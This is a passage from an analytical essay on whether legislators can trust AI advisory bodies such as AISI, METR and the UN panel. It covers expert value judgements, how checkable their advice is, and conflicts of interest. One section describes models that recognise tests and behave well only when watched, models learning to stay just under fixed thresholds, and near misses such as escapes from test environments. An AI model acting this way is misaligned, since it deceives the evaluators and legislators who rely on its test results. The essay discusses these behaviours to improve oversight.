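The two experts agree on every fact about the model and still give opposite advice. More testing won't settle their disagreement unless it moves the estimate above 4.8% or below 1%. A legislator who defers to either expert also accepts that expert's view of how bad harm is compared with delay.

The 2% estimate can contain a value judgement too, so the experts may not avoid this problem by reporting only that number. Suppose, for simplicity, that the estimate came directly from 500 simulated attacks on a hospital network, of which 10 clearly succeeded. In another 15, the model got into the network but the testers couldn't tell whether it would have done serious damage. The estimated risk is 2% if they count these as failures and 5% if they count them as successes. At 5%, even the first expert would hold the model back. The more testers worry about missing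 a danger rather than raising a false alarm, the more reason they have to count the doubtful cases as successes.

In Douglas's account, values may properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but they can't in themselves be a reason to accept a claim. The testers may consider the stakes when they classify the 15 doubtful attacks, but they may not classify a clear failure as a success because they want the model banned.

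An advisory body can also change a result by changing a definition. Cairns's *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem* examines how the World Health Organization (WHO) handled H1N1 influenza, or swine flu, in 2009. The WHO couldn't order governments to respond to an outbreak, but many had plans that depended on it declaring a pandemic. In 2003 it had described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May 2009, when H1N1 was spreading fast but nobody yet knew how deadly it was, the WHO shortened this description and removed the mention of deaths. It declared a pandemic in June. The illness turned out to be mild for most people. The Council of Europe later accused the WHO of redefining the word, but the WHO replied that it had changed a description and not a definition.

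Cairns finds the caution reasonable, since waiting might have led to many deaths and acting early risked mainly economic losses. He objects to how the WHO turned that caution into a new definition. Its director-general made the declaration on the advice of a 15-person emergency committee that met in private. Delegates from the WHO's 194 member states had met that same May, but they discussed sharing viruses and vaccines, not the meaning of "pandemic". Their governments then had to use plans they had made for a different kind of event.

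The same thing could happen with AI. Laws and company policies increasingly refer to thresholds, such as a level of capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. If a safety institute revised its definition of a dangerous capability halfway through testing a model that worried its staff, the model would count as dangerous under the new definition, and legislators might not notice that the standard had changed.

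AI experts don't generally claim the right to set these thresholds alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). In the autumn of 2024, 166 of them took part.

| Statement about thresholds | Average answer |
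|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should provide input | 1.43 |
| AI companies should provide input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should provide input | 1.04 |
| The public should provide input | 0.66 |

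The experts favoured consulting the public, but they favoured consulting the companies more. Some worried that people without technical knowledge would have little to contribute. That worry is sensible when it concerns measuring a risk but not when it concerns deciding how much risk to accept, and the survey didn't ask about the two separately. The participants were also almost neutral (−0.02) on whether the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, should guide the thresholds for AI.

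Their answers also varied with where they worked. Those outside the private sector agreed (0.79) that the computing power used in training should help decide which models need closer scrutiny, while those inside it slightly disagreed (−0.17). The private-sector group also gave weaker support to requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). People in companies may know something the others don't, or they may be influenced by the fact that they would have to comply. A legislator who deferred to experts on either point would get a different answer depending on which experts she asked.

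One reply is that a body can state its value assumptions. In the example, the testers could publish both figures, 2% and 5%, and explain how they treated the doubtful attacks. They could add that at 2% it makes sense to hold the model back for anyone who thinks serious harm is more than 49 times as bad as a needless delay, and that at 5% the threshold falls to 19 times. Each legislator could then apply her own values to the same report. This is more useful than a bare recommendation, which can't be neutral. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián 2024) makes a similar point, citing the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, that expert committees can't give specific recommendations and also remain neutral about values. However, no report could list every judgement of this kind, because scientists make them at every stage, from choosing the question to wording the summary.

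Another reply is to take the values from the public. Andrew Schroeder, a philosopher Cairns discusses, proposes that scientists use the values most people hold, which they could often find in existing data. This is easy for the scientists but may neglect minorities. Pamuk proposes "science courts", in which experts argue opposing cases before a representative jury of citizens. These give the public a more active role but take much longer, and Cairns doubts that juries can be free of the inequalities around them. If the WHO's member states had acted as the jury in 2009, for example, poorer countries might have hesitated to vote against their creditors.

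Cairns's own solution is to have the public decide less often. He compares the WHO's problem with a slander trial. Legislators, who answer to voters, define slander. Jurors then decide whether there is enough evidence that the defendant committed it, which requires weighing the danger of convicting an innocent person against that of acquitting a guilty one. Jurors aren't expected to poll the public first, but they also can't rewrite the law to fit the verdict they want. Similarly, the public or its representatives could define a pandemic, and health experts could decide when one had begun. Legislators can also deliberately leave a definition loose so that officials can respond to unusual cases, as American law does with disability.

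For frontier AI, this again supports the limited delegation favoured by the economic models, in which parliament sets a threshold and a safety institute applies it. Parliament could also set a standard of proof, as the law does for jurors, so that testers know how to treat doubtful results. Cairns's proposal saves effort because experts apply definitions far more often than anyone changes them. It would save less if each generation of AI models needed a new definition.

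Public bodies of this kind also need somebody to act on their conclusions. In 2019 France chose 150 citizens by lot for a convention on climate policy. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) treats the convention as a possible model for AI. After several months of study, the citizens produced 149 proposals, which the president had promised to submit "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or for direct implementation. The government's 2021 law weakened several of the main proposals, and most never took effect in their original form. Some members also felt that the experts assisting them were steering the discussion.

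The French climate convention reversed Christiano's division of labour, in which citizens choose the aims of policy and experts work out the means. The government had already set the aim, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions of at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and asked citizens how to achieve it. A convention on AI would do better to ask citizens how much risk they would accept, and for what benefits, and leave specialists to design the safety tests.

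### The wrong mix of experts

In 2023, as Congress began to debate AI, some legislators argued for leaving the subject to specialists. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had drafted a bill for a new AI agency, said that "legislators lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines" and wanted an agency with "tech-savvy personnel". In New Jersey, the sponsor of a bill to create a state "artificial intelligence officer" thought it unwise for a legislator to "overprescribe" AI policy and preferred to let people with deep experience in the field work it out.

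In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) quotes both statements as signs of excessive deference to technologists. Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, doesn't oppose an expert agency, only one led by technologists alone. AI affects medicine, transport, copyright and employment, and knowing how to build a model gives someone no special knowledge of these fields. Yet 22 of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

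Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force on whether the United States should give researchers shared access to computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, but the reason for sharing was economic. People feared that the price of computing kept all but the largest companies out of AI research. The task force's 104-page report has detailed plans for running the service but only two paragraphs on the problem it was supposed to solve. Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting that computing is usually not a substantial barrier. That depends on what a newcomer wants to do, since a small firm can build a product on someone else's model without being able to train its own. But economists would have been more likely to ask whether the price of computing was a barrier.

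Some of his other examples are less relevant to independent advice. He complains that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had a large influence on politicians, and that Altman's proposal to license powerful models soon inspired a bill in Pennsylvania. This is a reason to be wary of companies that offer to write their own rules. It applies less to a state institute that tests those companies' models, even if the institute employs the same sort of engineer.

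Another criticism is that the bodies look for exotic future dangers and neglect people whom AI already harms. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, professors at the University of Edinburgh, made it in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023. They were writing about Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, which was recruiting technical experts "at start-up speed". The summit left out existing systems that its organisers considered low-risk, and Vallor and Luger asked for whom the risk was low.

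Vallor and Luger point out that engineers' safety tests have left people out before, and flawed devices have passed those tests. Car makers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, worked less well on darker skin, so during the Covid-19 pandemic they often failed to detect dangerously low levels in some of the worst-affected patients. Vallor and Luger would add social scientists, lawyers, philosophers and others to AI safety teams. They note that such mixed teams developed many of the methods researchers already use to find faults in AI models.

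The criticism still applies to AISI, and the British government partly conceded it in 2025, when it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. There is a reasonable case for such a specialist body, because few other organisations can test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, while courts and equality regulators can deal with a biased hiring tool. But a government with one well-funded institute for future catastrophes and no equivalent for present harms will hear much more about the catastrophes. The criticism applies less to the UN panel, because its remit is wider.

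The best reply to both complaints is that legislating without technical experts would be worse. Mittelsteadt himself supplies some of the evidence. In a survey he cites, 87% of American federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and half of agencies reported that an attempt to introduce AI had failed for lack of expertise. He also mentions the disastrous 2013 launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website. These failures show that governments can run computer systems badly when they lack skilled staff, but they are weaker evidence that governments need technical experts to write laws.

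A limit on computing power is a closer example. The experts in the threshold survey agreed (1.20) that it should not be the only test of whether a model's risk is unacceptable, although it looks ideal for a legislature because it is a single number that officials can check. People who answered a public consultation alongside the survey warned that developers could get round such a limit, and that newer methods achieve good results with less computing. Few economists or philosophers would have spotted the problem, and a parliament without technical advice could easily pass a law that burdened harmless models and missed dangerous ones.

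Ter-Minassian favours a mixture of expert and public control, but she gives two further arguments for expert leadership. The first is that AI changes faster than democratic institutions can usually decide, and the second is that the public hears exaggerated accounts of its dangers and benefits. She also cites Covid-19 lockdowns as a case where epidemiologists' knowledge had to override public opinion. That example is less convincing, because elected governments imposed many of the lockdowns after weighing the advice against other concerns, as Lafont would have them do.

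Governments need more technologists, as Mittelsteadt, Vallor and Luger all accept, but that doesn't show that technologists should be in charge. All three recommend a wider range of experts instead, but a legislator who already struggles to judge one kind of expert would then have to judge several and combine their advice. Špecián notes that this job often falls to expert committees, whose members have no mandate to make the value judgements it involves. Still, the legislator would at least know that the technologists' advice was incomplete.

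### How much deference survives

The argument from self-government hardly applies to deference in belief. Lafont does not object to a legislator who takes an institute's word for what a model can do. Under this argument, deference in action is acceptable only where elected politicians have already set the aim and people can challenge the result. A member of parliament may reasonably let testers decide how to check for a capability that parliament has banned, but she shouldn't let them decide what to ban.

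Inductive risk is a stronger objection to deference, because it affects belief as well as action. A legislator who accepts a 2% estimate may also be accepting the testers' view of which mistakes matter most. In most cases this is tolerable if the body explains how it treated doubtful results and she can ask whether treating them differently would have changed the answer. If the body gives her only a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous", with no threshold and no account of the doubtful cases, she has no good reason to defer to it in either belief or action.

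Mittelsteadt, Vallor and Luger give a member of the public a reason not to adopt technologists' priorities as her own, though no reason to doubt what technologists say about the things they have tested. Suppose an institute warns that a new model could help attackers break into a hospital's network. She can believe the warning and still ask whether the hospital's existing AI tools work as well for dark-skinned patients as for everyone else, which the institute may never have tested.

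## Can anyone see whether an advisory body was right?

A legislator who believes an institute's warning about hospital networks will want to know a few years later whether it was right, because a correct warning would give her a reason to believe the next one. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a layperson can get about an expert, but that laypeople can seldom get it. Advisers on frontier AI have particular trouble building a track record because they often warn about events that are rare, years away, or preventable if people heed the warning.

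Some of an advisory body's claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone can wait a year and see whether a model reached a predicted test score. But if an expert says there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and none happens, that expert may have been right, too worried or not worried enough.

### Four types of agency

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies into four types in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, based on whether managers could observe the staff's daily work, which he called outputs, and whether they could observe its outcomes. Legislators and voters can ask the same questions, although they see less than managers do. The last column of the table applies his types to advice on AI.

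| Type | Outputs visible | Outcomes visible | Wilson's example | Advice on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | A forecast of next year's test scores |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | A published evaluation or risk report |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Private help with closing a jailbreak |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrols | A confidential warning of catastrophe |

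Most of what the advisory bodies publish is procedural, meaning that outsiders can see the work but can't easily see its results. AISI's figures on cyber attacks are public, but nobody can count the attacks that failed because a hospital had read those figures. A public warning of catastrophe is also procedural, since the outcome may not be clear for decades. Craft work, where outsiders can see the results but not the work, is less common. For example, if an institute privately helps a company close a jailbreak, outsiders can attack the released model to find out whether the jailbreak still works.

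A published evaluation may show outsiders less than it seems to. In Kapoor's example of the flight-booking agent, a careless tester and a careful one can report the same result, so a legislator who sees only the score can't judge how carefully the test was done. For her, the evaluation is close to coping work, in which outsiders can observe neither what was done nor whether it succeeded. CAISSI's work became coping work for everyone outside government when the centre stopped publishing.

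When nobody can see outcomes, people may judge a body by its outputs instead. *Getting better but feeling worse?* (Gregory, 2000) criticises New Zealand's Public Finance Act for encouraging this. The Act separated outputs from outcomes, which gave officials a reason to concentrate on outputs because they were easier to measure. Sociologists call this goal displacement, where the means become ends in themselves. An AI institute that had to justify its budget by the number of models it tested might run many quick tests instead of a few thorough ones. Gregory gives no specific case of the Act doing this damage, so his argument is more a warning than a finding. But he reports that by 1999 the country's State Services Commission was worried about the accountability system, which had become so complex that ministers struggled to get an overview of how a department was doing.

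Outcome statistics can mislead as well. Wilson (1993) points out in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* that the police don't necessarily deserve blame when murders rise or credit when they fall. The usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, measure what the police do and may be unrelated to how safe people are. Similarly, if attacks on hospitals doubled in the year after an institute's warning, the institute might have done badly, or the attackers might have had better AI models.

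### What a drug regulator can see

The FDA has the same problem with rare harms, yet it can usually find out whether a drug is safe enough to sell. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), co-written by a historian of the agency, examines whether the FDA's methods would suit AI. Under these methods, which the paper calls approval regulation, a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. The paper lists the conditions that make this possible for drugs and concludes that frontier AI may not yet meet them, though it could later. An advisory body needs some of the same conditions to give good advice, even though it doesn't approve products.

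**An identifiable product.** A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. An AI model is easier to alter. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) or connect it to new tools, and either may change what it can do. It is then unclear whether the altered model is a new product and whether the old test results still apply. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that a tester who uses a company's model over the internet may not know whether the company has since changed it. An adviser needs an identifiable product as much as a regulator does, because people could be reassured about a dangerous version by a report on a safer one.

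Regulators know which companies develop drugs because those companies seek patents and run trials. The main AI developers are also well known, and the price of training a frontier model keeps their number small. But cheaper methods could let many small organisations enter the field, and the firms that deploy a model often didn't build it and may lack the information to test it properly. If a regulator doesn't find all of these firms, the dangerous ones may escape its rules. An adviser can do useful work on a handful of leading developers if it makes clear that it hasn't examined the rest.

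**Measurable risk.** After decades of studying how drugs damage the liver, researchers know what to measure, and their trials are large enough for statistical analysis. AI testers have no comparable list of what could go wrong. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty, which can't be measured. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that much of the danger from AI is uncertainty. They compare AI testing with the stress tests that American financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, because nobody had imagined one.

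In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) thinks lawmakers have overlooked this distinction. She found 767 uses of "risk" in the EU's AI Act and 101 in Biden's 2023 order on AI, but no mention of uncertainty in the order and only of the legal kind in the Act. Counting words is weak evidence, since a law can provide for surprises without using the word "uncertainty", as the EU panel's power to issue an alert when it suspects a danger shows. Her broader complaint is fairer, because both sets of rules require whoever deploys an AI system (federal agencies, in the American case) to document how they manage risks that even its developers may not fully understand.

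Advisers need risks to be measurable at least as much as regulators do, because their influence depends on people believing their estimates. But when nobody knows how large a risk is, an adviser can say so, while a regulator still has to approve or reject the application.

**Observable testing.** The FDA knows when a company is testing a drug on people, because the company must register the drug first and hospitals and outside statisticians take part. Even so, one study of drugs approved in 2008 found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. An AI company can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone, and may not keep a full record. If it shows an adviser only the tests that went well, the adviser may not notice. Unlike a regulator, an adviser can't demand the rest, so it depends even more on the company's openness.

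AI development can be harder for advisers to observe than the sale of medicines. A company can't easily sell an unapproved medicine on a large scale, partly because insurers won't pay for it. Someone could develop an AI model in secret, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that data centre owners may notice. Models can also be dangerous before release. A failed drug usually goes unused, but a thief could copy the weights of an abandoned model. An adviser who hears only about released models will therefore miss part of the danger.

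The structure of the medical industry makes oversight easier, because only a limited number of firms work on any one disease, and doctors, insurers and courts help control how people use the products. In American banking, government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. AI has a small number of leading developers, but few of the professions and institutions that surround medicine. An advisory body can manage without as many examiners as banking has, but it still needs a profession of testers who can recognise each other's poor work, especially when legislators can't.

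A regulator must also be able to enforce its rules, including against companies that move abroad to avoid them. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the difficulty of measuring catastrophic risk the two greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI. Advisers have no rules to enforce, but they still have to measure catastrophic risk. A government could therefore set up a useful advisory body long before it could run an "FDA for AI", but it should expect the body to be least reliable about catastrophes.

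### What poor observability does

When people can't see results clearly, they have less reason to reward an adviser for good work. In the career-concerns model, an official gets credit for half of a good outcome if luck and ability have equal variance, but only one hundredth if the variance of luck is 99 times as large. In the second case, an official who cares only about reputation has almost no reason to work hard on that outcome. An AI tester in this position might prefer to write papers that colleagues will read.

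In the model of the "judge", slow feedback also strengthens the case for an independent body over a politician. But it also means voters learn slowly whether the body was any good, so the argument for trusting it with more power is strongest when they have the least evidence that it deserves it.

A simple example shows how slowly they might learn. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year under a good advisory body and a 2% chance under a bad one. A legislator starts by thinking that the body is equally likely to be good or bad. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should multiply the odds that it is good by:

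0.99¹⁰ / 0.98¹⁰ = 0.904 / 0.817 ≈ 1.11

The odds are now 1.11 to 1, or a probability of about 53%. She has learned almost nothing from a decade of safety, even though the good body halves the danger.

Now suppose the body also makes forecasts about AI that are right or wrong within a year. A good body is right 80% of the time and a bad one 60%. If 16 out of 20 forecasts are correct, she should multiply the odds by:

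(0.8 / 0.6)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.4)⁴ ≈ 6.2

That raises the probability to about 86%. She would need around 180 years without a catastrophe to become equally confident.

| What the legislator sees | Probability that the body is good |
|---|---|
| 10 years without a catastrophe | 53% |
| 50 years without a catastrophe | 62% |
| A catastrophe in the first year | 33% |
| 14 of 20 forecasts correct | 47% |
| 16 of 20 forecasts correct | 86% |
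| 18 of 20 forecasts correct | 98% |

Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that the body was bad. The forecasts are more informative, but a good body has only about a 63% chance of getting 16 or more right, so a legislator who dismissed every body below that mark would reject many good ones. The calculation also treats the forecasts as independent. If all 20 depended on five underlying developments, and the body judged four of them correctly, the probability that it was good would be only 61%. The legislator also has to assume that a body that forecasts well gives advice that prevents catastrophes, which may not be true.

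Warnings are also hard to judge because a government that heeds one may prevent the harm that would have shown it was right. Suppose that, when nobody acts, a good body's warnings come true 60% of the time and a bad body's 20%. If the government ignores a warning, the probability that the body is good rises from 50% to 75% if the harm occurs and falls to 33% if it doesn't.

If the government instead takes a precaution that is 95% effective and nothing happens, the probability should fall only from 50% to 49%. A voter who forgets about the precaution may treat the warning as a false alarm and lower the probability to 33%.

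### What can be checked now

Forecasts of AI progress already provide some evidence of how accurate experts are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose many questions included when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

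The Brier score is one way to grade such a forecast. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters' answer scores 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, while a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. Anyone can be unlucky on a single question, but the experts still seem to be erring in the same direction. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

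A legislator could reasonably conclude from experts' past forecasts that AI will improve faster than the typical expert expects. That wouldn't show that AI is more dangerous than they expect, because a model can become much better at mathematics without becoming any more likely to cause a disaster. The forecasts let her assess only one of the judgements that go into a warning, and the experts' other judgements may be better or worse.

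The measurements also have limits. METR measures AI progress by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current set of tasks. The measure is therefore weakest for the most capable models. This may also make some forecasts impossible to check, such as an expert's prediction that the horizon will reach 100 hours by a certain date.

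New tasks could solve METR's problem, but they wouldn't help with a model that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute argues that such behavior weakens the usual remedy for secrecy, which is to make companies disclose more. Rost begins with COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a statistician who saw it could understand it, so disclosure would work. With a frontier model, an evaluator might have the weights and the training records and still not know how the model would behave after release.

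Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with an accuracy of up to about 80%. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but if it does, it could badly distort the result. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers would then see the dangerous behaviour in only 2% of tests, and so would readers, even if the company published every result in full.

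The possibility that a model is holding back weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model breaks into a simulated hospital network, it is capable of doing so, but if it fails, it may have been unable to or may have held back. The economics of advice suggested the opposite, that a safety institute people suspect of alarmism is most believable when it says a model is fairly harmless. Its staff may have no motive to understate the danger, but the model may still have misled them.

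Rost also compares AI testers with nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges without being better physicists than the people they inspect. But he thinks someone who verifies an AI model's abilities needs abilities comparable to the model's. That seems too strong, because a tester who could never break into a network can still see whether a model has done so. His argument works better for plans or explanations that only an expert could judge.

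He offers his conclusions as hypotheses. He rated six systems of AI oversight alone, using his own framework. The systems that oversee the most capable models also tend to be the newest and weakest, so he can't tell which of these explains their problems. Disclosure may be more useful than he suggests if it covers how models behave in real use, where they have no test to recognise, or what researchers find when they study a model's internal workings.

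### How to make advice easier to check

The easiest remedy is for advisory bodies to publish predictions, each with a probability, a deadline and a criterion for deciding whether it came true. AISI could predict, for example, which of its cyber tasks the next generation of models will complete. A parliamentary committee should choose some of the questions, because a body that chose them all could improve its record by picking easy ones. The committee should also compare the body's accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. A body that can't beat the rule may still run good tests, but its forecasts add little to what the rule already predicts.

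A body could also announce in advance what test result would lead it to issue a warning. American regulators let makers of AI medical devices list the changes they expect to make, and require a new review only for changes beyond that list. Rost thinks AI companies could specify thresholds and tests in the same way. Doing this would prevent an advisory body from changing its definitions mid-crisis, as the WHO was criticised for doing over swine flu. However, he warns that a model able to recognise tests might learn to stay just inside a fixed limit, so testers would have to keep some tests secret until afterwards.

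Replication, in which a second team repeats a test, is good at catching ordinary mistakes. AISI has made this easier by releasing Inspect, its evaluation software, for anyone to use. But the second team also needs access to the model, and university researchers can't train their own copy of a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train, so companies would have to give access to more than one group. If the model recognises the test, both teams may get the same wrong answer, so the second team should sometimes design a different test for the same danger.

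Catastrophes are too rare to show quickly whether a body was right, and incident reports may be the most informative remedy. Drug regulators often can't wait to see whether a cancer drug prolongs lives, so they check whether it shrinks tumours, which Carpenter and Ezell describe as a stand-in that researchers can measure sooner. Near misses, such as models escaping from a test environment, could play the same role for AI. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. In the earlier example, there would then be about 10 a year under a good body and about 20 under a bad one. If near misses occur independently, a single year with 10 of them would raise the probability that the body is good from 50% to 96%, whereas ten years without a catastrophe would raise it only to 53%.

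That figure depends on companies reporting every near miss. If companies under the bad body hid half of their 20, both bodies would report 10 and look the same. A rise in reports could even be a sign of improving safety, if it came from companies becoming more honest. Stand-in measures can also mislead. A drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, and a company could stop small escapes without getting better at preventing a large one.

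Rost doubts that incident reporting works when the reporting company has no overseer but itself. He notes that California's SB 53 contains the first compulsory incident-reporting rules for frontier models, and that Britain has no effective system for AI incidents. But developers needn't be the only source of reports. A hospital knows when someone has attacked its network, and a cloud provider may notice an agent using its computers without permission. Letting them report directly to an advisory body would make it harder for a developer to hide an incident.

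Registration would help show which models exist to be tested. Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government before selling access to them. They would disclose each model's size, the computing power and data used, the tests they ran and what they know about its abilities and risks. The models wouldn't have to pass any test to be registered. Businesses that buy access would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration could quickly stop its sale if a serious danger emerged.

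Hadfield would keep these disclosures confidential to the government, because she wants to inform officials, not the public. An advisory body with access to the register would know which models it hadn't tested, and could later compare a company's account of a model with what happened. Voters would have to take the body's word for this. A government could reduce the problem by publishing the name of each registered model and whether an outside body had tested it. In Britain this would fill a gap that Rost identifies, since nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses to let AISI test a model before release. But registration can't reveal anything about a model that the company itself doesn't know.

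For more ordinary dangers, governments could measure outcomes on a small scale. Wilson suggested that police stop relying on city-wide crime rates and study particular neighbourhoods before and after they act, for example by paying a resident to count drug dealers at set times. An AI institute could likewise check how many hospitals had a certain network weakness before its warning and how many still had it six months later. Hospitals that ignored the warning would show what might have happened without it. But those hospitals may be worse run in other ways, so if the institute couldn't help every hospital at once, it could make a fairer comparison by offering help in random order. No such comparison exists for a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

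Somebody outside the body still has to read this material. Gregory thought better research staff for parliamentary committees would give New Zealand more real accountability than more performance measures would. A committee with two or three people who understood AI testing could ask for the full record of an agent's steps, not just the score, and check whether last year's predictions came true.

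None of these arrangements would quickly produce experience comparable to the FDA's. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections of products already on sale, added a review before sale in the 1930s and did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think governments could similarly learn from lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, how to design stricter ones. They concede that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because the worst accidents might be hard to recover from. A legislator who waits to see whether an advisory body is right about catastrophes could therefore wait too long, but she could learn fairly soon from 20 scored forecasts a year whether it at least understands the technology.

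## Are the advisory bodies independent of companies and governments?

To judge whether an advisory body would publish a finding that upset the people it relies on, a legislator has to ask who could influence the body and how. Scoring twenty of its forecasts a year would show whether it understands AI, but not whether it would publish such a finding. The British government funds AISI, so the institute doesn't need the AI companies' money, but it can't test their models unless they agree. METR doesn't answer to a minister, but it also needs the companies' agreement to test their models.

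### Money, appointments, access and publication

Funding is more likely to affect what an advisory body studies than the scores it reports, because another team might expose a false score. Funders seldom have to ask for a particular conclusion, since staff who know which findings would endanger next year's budget may avoid the subjects that produce them.

A government that wants reassuring advice can appoint experts who sincerely aren't worried, and they will pass every check for honesty. If it can also dismiss members at will, any who are worried have a reason to keep quiet.

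A company has leverage over its testers because it can refuse to show its next model to one who publishes a harsh report. Even if no tester softens a report, companies can invite back only the lenient ones, which makes the published results too reassuring on average. A company can also limit a tester to a few days with a model, in which case finding no problems is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

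Whoever controls publication can mislead people without changing any report. Suppose an institute tests 200 models and finds a serious problem in 60 of them. Ordinary delays hold up 10% of its reports, whatever they contain, and a minister blocks half of the remaining bad ones. Legislators receive 126 reassuring reports and 27 alarming ones. They would conclude that 18% of models have a serious problem, when the true figure is 30%. Of the 47 models they hear nothing about, 33 (70%) have a serious problem. A missing report is therefore evidence of a problem, but only people who know that the institute tested the model can use that evidence.

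### Who pays for the UN panel and who sits on it

When Secretary-General António Guterres presented his 40 candidates for the UN panel in February 2026, he called them "independent of any government, company, or institution". According to the UN transcript, a reporter then asked how an organisation running out of money would support them, since the resolution creating the panel offered help only "within existing resources". Guterres said he was sure that funding would be found.

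Support for the UN Scientific Panel on AI came from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry. A week after the panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised how little the public knows about this support (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The panel named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and didn't separate money from help in kind, though the researchers say this isn't evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

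They also found no published declarations of members' interests. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, written before the report came out, members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. Both can be true if the UN collects the declarations but doesn't publish them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations and set up such a committee, with rules on when a member must withdraw from a topic.

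On 25 September, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN did so only after Byline Times had exposed the ties, which is awkward because its FAQ had presented disclosure as a safeguard of impartiality, and disclosure works best when the public hears about a conflict from the institution first.

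Readers can't tell from these ties which way the panel's advice might lean. Someone with shares in a developer may want reassuring reports, someone who funds AI safety research may want alarming ones, and one wealthy donor can do both. In the models of advice discussed earlier, not knowing which way an adviser is biased is itself a reason to be careful about handing over a decision.

Some members have more direct ties. Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a big American technology company. One member is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. Citizen Portal's summary of a briefing quotes a UN official as saying that members aren't paid for their work on the panel, so these members presumably still depend on their employers for a salary, even though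 they serve "in a personal capacity".

Advisers' interests can also push them towards alarm. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. The more dangerous other AI seems, the more valuable LawZero's work looks.

It is hard to tell from members' statements whether their jobs have influenced them. On 21 September a journalist asked Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, about recent claims that AI could kill everyone. She answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her employer would probably agree. But Maria Ressa, the other co-chair and a journalist, also criticised apocalyptic talk at the event, and Bengio said that shouting only invites others to shout back. A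 legislator who dismissed Barral's remark because of her job would still have to consider what Ressa and Bengio said.

### What the panel relies on and leaves out

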